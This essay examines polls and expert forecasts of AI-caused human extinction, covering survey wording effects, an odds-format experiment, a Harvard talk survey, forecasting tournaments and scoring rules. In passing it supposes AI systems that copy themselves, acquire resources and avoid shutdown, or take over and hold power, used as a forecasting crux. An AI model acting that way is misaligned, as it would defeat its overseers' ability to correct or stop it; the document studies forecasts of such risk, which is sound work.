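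### Polls in numbers and polls in words

Rethink Priorities, a research group, got a much higher figure from Americans in 2023. The respondents' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1% (Elsey and Moss, 2024, *British public perception of existential risks*). This can happen if many people answer about 1% and the rest spread their answers over the scale. A journalist could accurately report either that Americans most often put the risk at about 1% or that half of them put it at about 15% or more, and readers would get very different impressions.

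It's hard to say why one survey got 2% and the other 15%. One sampled college graduates and the other sampled American adults generally, the questionnaires differed, and ChatGPT came out between them.

Pollsters more often ask people to describe the risk in words than to give a number, and they did so again after Coxon resigned. Public First, a London research firm, questioned 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* adds that 15% saw a very small risk and 7% none. We can't convert these answers into probabilities, because one respondent may call Hubinger's "more than 10%" a moderate risk, while another, who would stay off a bus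 with a 3% chance of crashing, calls 3% significant.

Different wordings also produce very different results. Polling for Yahoo in October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). Seven months later, 27% of 3,008 registered voters said extinction from AI was likely (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). I doubt that Americans became half as worried in seven months, since the samples and the questions differed.

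Questions about concern give different figures. In March 2026, 41% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, 73% were concerned about a potential AI threat to human survival. AI is a technology, so the first group should be at least as large as the second. Concern may have risen between the two polls, since Hubinger's post appeared in that period, but "a technology" also doesn't bring any particular danger to mind.

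In the Yahoo poll, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, but Android Central reports that 61% of the same sample thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence". Those shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% called both outcomes likely. The two answers can be consistent, since a computer virus can be hard to control without being intelligent. Still, some respondents probably agreed with each statement as it came up, without comparing it with the others.

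More people pick AI as a likely cause of human extinction when the question mentions it. Elsey and Moss asked about 1,450 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They estimate that 9% of the public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and similar weapons. When YouGov offered a list to choose from, about 17% picked AI, even though its respondents apparently chose fewer causes each, which lowered the figure for climate change to 38%. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible when they see it, or that they may think of it but worry about looking silly.

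### The same people, answering in odds

Karger's team later asked people from its public sample about extinction again, in a different format. It first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each catastrophe.

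| Human extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, after the examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

People who retell this result sometimes mistakenly apply the 30 million figure to extinction from any cause. The median fell nearly a millionfold in both rows.

Karger says that people "changed their beliefs a lot", which suggests that the drop was not just an effect of using the median. Medians can exaggerate such a change, as they did in the surveys of AI researchers.

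The second set of answers isn't necessarily better. If the risk of extinction from all causes were 1 in 15 million every 78 years, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, about twice as long as there have been animals. The answer for AI, 1 in 30 million, is just as bold. Giving the tournament's AI experts a 1 in 900,000 chance of being right about 3% is enough to reach that figure, even with no risk at all if they are wrong. People who write 1 in 30 million are claiming to be extremely sure that AI won't cause extinction, and I suspect few of them would say so if asked directly.

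### Three explanations for the drop

Some critics of the percentage figures think the format itself pushes answers up. We mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, in election forecasts or exam marks, so a person who means "possible but extremely unlikely" writes 1% or 2%. Odds are more familiar from lotteries, where one in a million is an ordinary number. In a 2018 online survey, 395 Americans typed in the percentage chance that humanity would be wiped out in the next 100 years. About 20% typed 0 and 12% typed 1, but only 4% gave anything in between, although that range covers every risk from just under one in a hundred down to one in a trillion.

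According to Karger, an interviewer asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan claimed to be an optimist and, in Karger's paraphrase, settled on about 15%. Khan was presumably using 15% to mean "not very likely", which is reasonable for rain, but 15% is an odd estimate for an optimist to give for human extinction.

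The percentage format can't fully explain the higher estimates for 2100, though. When asked for a percentage, the 912 graduates gave a median of 0.001% for extinction from AI by 2030. So people can write very small percentages for outcomes they find absurd, and they apparently don't find extinction from AI by 2100 absurd.

The examples may also have pulled answers down through anchoring, the tendency to answer close to a number one has just seen. Both new medians are slightly below the 1 in 10 million given for the newborn president. When Karger's team reran the survey without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger thinks these people may have no sense of how small the numbers are, or may be using the bottom of any scale to mean "very low". In the second case they have an opinion about the risk, but the number they chose doesn't measure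 it.

A third explanation is that people don't scale their answers to the size of the event. The tournament counted humanity as extinct only if fewer than 5,000 people were left. A reader commenting on Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, suspects that many forecasters had in mind a disaster that kills 99% or 99.99% of us. A 99% loss would leave 80 million people alive. Leaving only 5,000 would take a loss of 99.99994%, which is presumably much less likely, but both disasters look like the end of the world when you imagine them.

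Respondents can neglect the length of the period too. The graduates' medians for extinction through nuclear war were 1% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If the yearly risk implied by the first figure had continued, the total by 2100 would be about 9%. It seems more likely that respondents used 1% to mean "a small chance" than that they expected the risk to fall so sharply. The war in Ukraine might have made the next few years look unusually dangerous in 2022, but the medians, taken at face value, imply no risk between 2030 and 2050.

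Because the institute changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, its result doesn't separate their effects. A better test would split people into four groups. Two would answer in percentages and two in odds, and in each pair one group would see rare events and the other only common ones, such as a die landing on five. Showing one of the percentage groups rare events, such as lightning at 0.0003%, would test the effect of the examples without the odds format. Using fresh respondents would also help, since people who see ten tiny probabilities and are then asked the same question again may conclude that the researchers thought their first answer was too high.

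### Whether examples correct people or mislead them

We can check estimates for events that happen often enough to count. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. Karger then mentioned that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that allergies probably kill more people than lightning does and raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000. The actual figure is around 1 in 50,000. So an example can also push an estimate up, and here it made the estimate more accurate.

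Karger expects that giving people reference points will usually improve their estimates of rare events, but said in 2024 that nobody yet knew. An early experiment with a few hundred people, led by his colleague Pavel Atanasov, suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild controlled what each person saw, so they knew the right answers. They also found that accuracy depended strongly on the method of asking. Lay people's intuitions could be highly accurate, and people did well when they built up a whole distribution on a screen.

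Both experiments show how to ask about things that people have some information on. Rodriguez knew something about bees and allergies, which made the lightning figure useful. But the odds of lightning don't help anyone judge whether an AI system would resist being switched off.

When Karger gave the interview in September 2024, nobody had asked the tournament's experts or superforecasters the odds question, though the team might do so later. A year earlier, Morris had described plans to test whether top forecasters can estimate tiny probabilities without contradicting themselves, and whether their estimates are accurate in simulated worlds where the right answer is known. Another plan was to ask people only whether a risk is higher or lower than, say, the risk of being struck by lightning.

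I expect specialists to move less than the public, because most of the AI experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. But even a smaller shift could matter a great deal. If switching to odds lowered the AI experts' 3% by a factor of only a thousand, it would become about 1 in 33,000. Training in mathematics may not protect people from misjudging small probabilities either. In a 1948 experiment by Preston and Baratta, professors of mathematics, statistics and psychology overvalued them much as students did.

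Morris adds that people in general usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. So asking the question may create some of the worry that the researcher records. In the 2018 survey, 49 of the 395 respondents volunteered that they rarely or never think about human extinction.

### An audience before and after a talk

The Harvard audience whose mean estimate was 50.5% had thought about extinction at least enough to attend a lecture on it. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares also wrote the paper about the event, *Views on AI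 Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same anonymous questions before and after. They chose from seven ranges, such as 5–20% and 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range to calculate averages. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 chose a higher range.

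| Knew the arguments beforehand | People | Went up | Unchanged | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing about the subject. Newcomers moved most, which makes sense if the arguments were new to them, and they also gained the most confidence in their answers after about an hour. The "experts" who became less worried were two people, and if each moved down one 20-point range, that would produce the whole −4.

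Before the talk, people's estimates had no significant relation to how much they had read, and afterwards the people who had read least tended to be the most worried. If hearing the arguments raised estimates permanently, those who already knew them well should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers. Perhaps the effect of a talk wears off, or the people who had read a great deal had also read replies to the arguments. Perhaps the newcomers who came were those who already agreed with the book's title. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and a third survey some months later would have helped.

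Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much came from answering the same question twice in an evening, in a room where people had just heard a speaker whose book predicts everyone's death. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers, although the poll was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they weren't persuaded.

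The 50.5% also can't be generalized to the public, or even to Harvard undergraduates, because the sample was far from typical. Before the talk, 93% of participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

The answer options have the same problem as the percentages. The lowest range was "under 5%", so someone who thought the chance was 1 in 30 million had to choose the same option as someone who thought it was 4%, and both counted as 2.5% in the average. The other six ranges all covered higher probabilities. The 5–20% range was labelled "unlikely" and the 20–40% range "possible but unlikely", so someone who thought extinction was unlikely could be counted as 30%.

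### Whether there is an opinion to report

Someone who already had a credence of 2% would have written "1 in 50" on the second form. By Karger's account, many of the graduates didn't, so they probably had no figure in mind before they were asked. They worked one out on the spot, and the wording of the form affected their answer. A poll reporting that the public puts the chance of extinction from AI at 2% therefore partly reflects how the question was asked, whereas a poll of dog ownership records something that was true before anyone asked.

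The graduates still seem to have had an opinion, because their view of AI relative to other risks hardly changed. AI accounts for about 40% of the total risk in the percentage medians and half of it in the odds medians. Many of them probably believe something like "it could happen, it's very unlikely, and AI would be one of the main ways". That is a perfectly good opinion, and more people should be willing to leave it at that, but it isn't precise enough to determine a number between 1 in 30 million and 1 in 50.

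That range is too wide to settle some decisions. If a minister needs to know whether the risk is above 0.02%, as in the example of the $10 billion safety rule, the first form of the question gives an estimate above the threshold and the second gives one below it. Treating the two answers as the ends of an imprecise probability would be honest, but it wouldn't tell the minister what to do.

People's priorities are another sign of whether they believe what they tell pollsters. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. So most of the voters who called extinction likely did not name AI. Their ranking makes sense if they think extinction is far off or that no politician could stop it, and some may think so. But others surely chose "likely" out of general pessimism about the world.

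Neither answer in the odds experiment is much evidence of how large the risk is. The graduates knew no more about AI on the second occasion than on the first, yet the change in wording moved their answers by a factor of 600,000. The experiment is sometimes used to argue that AI extinction must be extremely unlikely, because people gave tiny numbers as soon as they understood the scale. But a critic who rejects the 2% because it depends on the wording also has to reject the 1 in 30 million.

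Most respondents' estimates are unstable in this way, but a particular person's need not be. Someone who has thought through Carlsmith's six steps and has reasons for each could give consistent answers, such as 8% on one form and "about 1 in 12" on the other. Readers can test themselves by writing down an estimate as a percentage and, a week later, as "1 in N" next to a few risks whose size they have looked up. If the two answers are far apart and they can't say which one they would keep, they don't yet have a settled estimate.

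## What happens when experts and trained forecasters argue it out

The graduates whose median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million had nobody to argue with. The Forecasting Research Institute's main participants had months of argument. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 people estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war and disease, wrote out their reasons and tried to change one another's minds. Roughly half were superforecasters, generalists with a record of top accuracy on questions that resolve within a year or two. The rest were experts on the dangers themselves. (Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute's staff, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI, so the two figures have probably changed places.)

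### Paying for forecasts nobody can check

An ordinary forecasting tournament pays the people whose forecasts come closest to what happens. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) called such tournaments a poor fit for existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Nobody can collect a prize for predicting extinction, and survival would be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. If one person gives extinction by 2100 a 3% chance and another gives it 0.38%, they give survival 97% and 99.62%. By Bayes' rule, survival would favour the second forecast by a factor of only 1.03.

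The organisers paid for things they could observe. Participants could win money for accurate answers to short-term questions and for written arguments that persuaded other people. For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and the other superforecasters would say. More accurate predictions of those answers earned higher scores.

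Suppose two strangers each guess how many beans are in a jar, and each wins a prize for coming close to the other's guess. If they know nothing about each other except that they are looking at the same jar, the best either can do is estimate carefully and answer honestly. But the tournament's participants knew a lot about each other, so someone convinced that the superforecasters were badly underestimating the danger earned points by predicting their low estimate. The score therefore measures how well a person understands the other participants, and the organisers hoped that people who are good at that are also good at judging the world. Hadshar cites some evidence that this holds for short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether it holds for forecasts about 2100.

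The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction from AI than their groups did overall. Among the AI experts, the median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.24% for the top fifth of these predictors, compared with 3% for the whole group. Among the superforecasters, it was 0.088% for the top fifth, compared with 0.38% for the whole group.

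This is weaker support for low numbers than it seems. The top fifth of the AI experts was five people. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting one another, and Hadshar points out that they are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, which helps anyone whose own view is close to the average. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. If most participants had been as worried as they were, the same habit would have made them look good at predicting others.

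### 3% and 0.38%

The participants worked in four stages. They first gave forecasts alone, then revised them in teams of their own kind, then in teams that mixed experts with superforecasters, and finally after seeing what other teams had concluded. They wrote more than five million words along the way. These were the medians for AI at the end:

| Caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
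|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters', and by 2030 it is 200 times as high. Individuals differed much more than the medians did. Across both groups, the middle 90% of estimates for 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who said exactly zero. The report's narrow confidence intervals show only how precisely the researchers know each median, though readers sometimes take them as a sign that each group broadly agreed.

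Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same estimate of the chance that natural disasters such as asteroid strikes would cause extinction by 2100, about 0.004%. Karger takes this as evidence that experts aren't simply more pessimistic about everything. Both groups can consult a record of past asteroid strikes, but they disagreed about nuclear war and AI, where there was no such record. Nuclear experts put extinction through nuclear war at about 0.5% and superforecasters put it at 0.07%, a gap nearly as large as the one for AI. Experts' estimates may be higher because studying a danger teaches them how bad it is, or because people who already think a danger is bad choose to study it.

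The experts and superforecasters disagreed more about what would follow from AI progress than about the progress itself. According to Karger's interview with Rodriguez and Harris, the experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060, which is not a big difference for a forecast of this kind. But the AI experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters put it at 2% to 3%. Many superforecasters seem to have expected very capable machines but otherwise about the usual pace of change.

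A follow-up survey asked 78 superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070, and their median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 1%. Hadshar concludes that they more than quadrupled their estimate, from 0.225%. But the question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked for the probability of "human extinction" without naming a cause. The superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1%, so some of them may just have repeated that figure.

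The two groups agreed more about priorities. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity.

### Who stayed to argue

Few participants had changed their minds by the end, even among the most active. Several participants commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and their explanations are mostly mundane. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then waited over a week for feedback and forgotten the details by the time it came. The same person described a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames whose notes were often hasty. Another said they had never really changed anyone's mind in a written comment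 thread and wanted video calls.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, gave a fuller account, which Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The organisers had spread the debate over 59 questions, but McCluskey wanted to spend the time on a few, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the latest round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely. His one clear success was with someone who didn't see how an AI could understand cause and effect. He pointed this person to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, which weakened the objection, though he guessed that similar ones remained.

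McCluskey also met no expert with substantial knowledge of machine learning, though each participant interacted with only a fraction of the others. So "AI expert" may mean something different here than in the AI Impacts surveys, whose respondents had all published at leading AI venues.

About half of the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. We can't tell whether the experts who left were less worried than those who stayed, or just busier. One commenter suspects that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas. This may be less true of superforecasters, who already do this kind of thing as a hobby.

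Of the experts, 42% said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has long treated AI as a leading danger. The experts' greater involvement in it probably raised their median estimate, though the 42% covers experts on every risk, and the share among the 29 who gave AI estimates could be higher or lower. The median of 29 estimates is the fifteenth from the bottom. If the organisers had recruited six fewer people from the upper half, it would have been the twelfth.

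### Eight weeks and twenty-two people

Several critics thought the tournament had not given the worried side a fair chance, because that side had too few advocates and the sessions were too scattered. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again, with fewer people and much more intense discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this second attempt as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

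The researchers recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, from people who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in effective altruism helped them find eleven "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalists likely to put it above 10%. The sceptics read essays on why AI might make this the most important century in history, and they questioned specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind. Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

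| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Lowest and highest at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Most of the small changes in the estimates had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, which they would have noticed without the discussions. One had thought more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. It isn't clear that the sceptics became more worried, since their median estimate rose but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

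The spread within each group is at least as interesting as the gap between the two groups. The most worried sceptic ended at 2% and the least worried member of the other group at 2.4%, so those two nearly agreed, while the highest and lowest estimates among the sceptics differed by a factor of 20,000.

The researchers also defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than most people who publish a p(doom). It meant extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live comfortably but AI systems permanently hold all the power would not count. One concerned participant therefore lowered their estimate after deciding that a takeover was somewhat more likely to leave people alive. The concerned group put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years at 32%, and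 the sceptics put it at 1%. The sceptics' figure is eight times their estimate for existential catastrophe, which fits their view that killing most people is much easier than killing everyone, but the two groups were still far apart.

### Looking for a question that would settle it

Rosenberg and colleagues hoped that the disagreement about 2100 came from a disagreement about the next few years. If it did, the participants could name an event, wait to see whether it happened, and then agree. Together they came up with about 250 ideas for questions about such events. The participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the best four.

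One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this a chance of only about 1%, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%. Without such a finding, the concerned participants would become less worried, because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. A positive finding could even widen the gap, because the concerned participants would also become more worried, while the sceptics' estimate would rise by only about one percentage point.

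People who disagree can still know of a question that will settle their dispute, as when two people disagree completely about tomorrow's weather but know that they will agree by tomorrow night. So the Forecasting Research Institute isn't quite right when it suggests that a much better question was never likely to exist because people who knew of one would already disagree less. The result does show that the dispute about 2100 isn't just a dispute about 2030, since people on both sides can share a forecast of the next few years and still differ by a factor of more than 100 about the end of the century.

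The two groups also expected to learn from different things. News about how well researchers can control AI would move the concerned group most, while the sceptics would be moved more by the appearance of lethal new technology or a real system seeking power in harmful ways. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. This may be sensible, since peers who change their minds have probably learned something, but it also means that the members of each group are partly waiting for one another to move first.

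### What the disagreement rests on

The groups' estimates were closer when the question covered a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause human extinction, halve the population, or leave people so badly off that they rate their lives below 4 out of 10. The concerned participants put the chance of at least one of these at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

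Karger finds this agreement surprising. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They differed on when AI would have as much power over humans as humans now have over other species. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. Many sceptics, then, thought that things could go badly wrong but that there would be centuries to prevent it.

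Much of the agreement comes from how broad the question is, though. A thousand years is compatible with nearly any view of the timing, and a miserable population is much easier to imagine than an extinct one. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, it would come to about 2.7% by 2100. They gave existential catastrophe a 0.12% chance by then, so either they thought the milder outcomes were much more likely or they expected the danger to come late.

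The researchers found that the disagreement about dates rested on different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden end to humanity very unlikely. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. These are the reference classes that Freitas-Groff collected, and his figures showed that the choice between them can change an estimate a thousandfold. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the concerned group was more willing to rely on them.

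A commenter on the institute's summary noticed that the concerned group would not describe its own case as relying on a long chain of events. The first point in the group's summary of its position was that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. On that view, the sceptics' case relies on a long chain instead. The commenter also noticed that the sceptics left this point out of their summary of the concerned group's beliefs, which is some evidence against Rosenberg and colleagues' conclusion that the groups understood each other well.

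There were already signs in the tournament that the disagreement went beyond AI. Participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered disease. This pattern could reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is, formed long before they read any arguments about AI.

Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation of why nobody changed their estimates. People who weigh evidence perfectly should shift after months of hearing new arguments, but the participants behaved like people who look for confirmation of what they already think, and do so more freely when no result can embarrass them. In support, the researchers report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

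### The expert panel in 2026

The tournament took place before ChatGPT came out, and the adversarial collaboration was over by June 2023. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a survey the Forecasting Research Institute now runs, which puts monthly questions to computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

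This time the researchers asked for estimates under different assumptions about progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' medians for AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
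| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the 2026 panel's experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI, which implies a risk from AI of roughly 10%. That is slightly lower than the 12% that AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave for an AI catastrophe of the same size, even though they weren't told to assume rapid progress. AI has improved greatly since then, so the most likely reason for the lower estimate is that the institute asked different people. This supports the suspicion that the 2022 experts were more worried than a broader selection would have been.

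The published highlights give these catastrophe medians only for the experts, so they don't show whether superforecasters have moved closer to the experts since 2022. They give all three groups' estimates for a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Experts put that at 62%, superforecasters at 70% and the public at 35%.

Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about serious harm from AI, which rules out the idea that they simply don't take the technology seriously. A single airliner crash could meet the threshold for serious harm, although forecasters more often had in mind cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure. Some expected early disasters to frighten governments into acting before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Someone who reasons this way can consistently give a high probability to a small disaster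 and a very low one to a disaster on that scale.

The size of the event also explains why experts in another study that summer gave much higher estimates. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), the study counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or severe damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe. The institute's panel gave a 1% chance by 2030, even if progress is rapid, to the death of a tenth of humanity, which is about 800 times as many people. A fairer comparison is with the panel's smaller disaster, which its experts gave a one in four chance of coming by 2031 if it comes by 2050 at all. That works out at about a 16% chance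 overall by 2031.

### A percentage that was not a probability

To combine the panel's two columns of risk into one estimate, you need to know how likely rapid progress is. An earlier report on the panel seemed to give that probability. In it, the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would look most like the rapid scenario.

The institute had asked the experts what percentage of the panel's members would pick "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of what had happened, not how likely rapid progress was. It wanted an answer it could score later, the same problem that led it to reciprocal scoring, and votes can be counted. But the predicted share of votes is not the probability of rapid progress. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 12% likely, and expects 80% of the panel to choose that label if it happens and 15% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. The expert's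 answer should then be 0.12 × 80% + 0.88 × 15%, or about 23%.

Titotal published an analysis of the error after another reader spotted it, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected both its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The correction can't show how each expert understood the question. At least one respondent admitted to answering the simpler question by mistake, and others probably did too.

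The error makes little difference to the estimated risk of catastrophe. If progress short of "rapid" carries the same 2% risk as the slow scenario, a 23% chance of rapid progress gives a total risk of about 3.8% by 2100, and a 12% chance gives about 3%. But the mistake is a reason to be careful with survey numbers, because the organisers specialise in asking such questions and still misdescribed their own.

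### What a stalemate proves

If all 169 people had ended the tournament at 5%, their agreement would have been weaker evidence than it seems. The organisers' briefing on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, and people who share a starting point can easily agree without any of them having good evidence. People also come to agree out of politeness and fatigue. The participants had read the same documents and talked for four months, so their final forecasts were not independent of one another, unlike the crater and telescope counts of asteroids. In that respect, the forecasts they gave alone at the first stage are better evidence than the final ones.

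Lasting disagreement is more informative, mainly about the arguments. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration ended at 0.12% and 20%, and at least one of those must be far from what the evidence supports. To move from 0.12% to 20% by Bayes' rule, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. The sceptics' median changed by a factor of 1.2. So anyone who says the case for a high or low number is obvious to every informed person has to explain why 80 hours of argument had almost no effect on people who were paying attention.

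One commenter on the project thinks the stalemate counts mostly against the concerned side. The commenter argues that the superforecasters had little to lose by admitting that the risk was 2% or 3%, whereas AI safety researchers' careers and sense of mission depend on the danger being real, and that a complicated argument probably isn't good enough if it can't move people chosen for good judgement. This has some force, but the organisers chose the sceptics from people who still gave less than 1% after the 2022 tournament. Months of argument had already failed to move them, so it isn't surprising that two more months failed as well. Short-term accuracy doesn't favour the superforecasters either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally good on 38 questions settled by mid-2025.

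A participant's estimate can still be better than a random guess even if it persuaded nobody. The collaboration also produced an unusual way to check the estimates, because in 2023 its participants wrote down what would change them and by how much. If testers report by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself and avoid shutdown, a sceptic who promised to go from 0.1% to 1% should do so. If no such report appears, the concerned participants should lower their estimates. Whether participants update as they promised will show whether their estimates respond to evidence.

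## Whether past accuracy can vouch for an extinction estimate

People often trust a forecast because the forecaster has usually been right before, even if they can't follow the reasoning. Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, so a forecaster's record on other questions can support an extinction estimate only if someone shows that the skill carries over.

### Grading a probability

A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain isn't wrong just because the day stays dry. To grade such forecasts, we need many of them and a scoring rule, a formula that turns each probability and its outcome into a number. The most common is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with rain counted as 1 and a dry day as 0. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, if it rains and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast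 of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A 70% forecast of rain scores −0.36 if it rains (the logarithm of 0.7) and −1.20 if it stays dry (the logarithm of 0.3). A perfect score is zero, and always saying 50% scores −0.69.

Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely can expect a Brier score of 0.21 by saying so. Exaggerating to 90% worsens the expected score to 0.25, and claiming certainty worsens it to 0.30.

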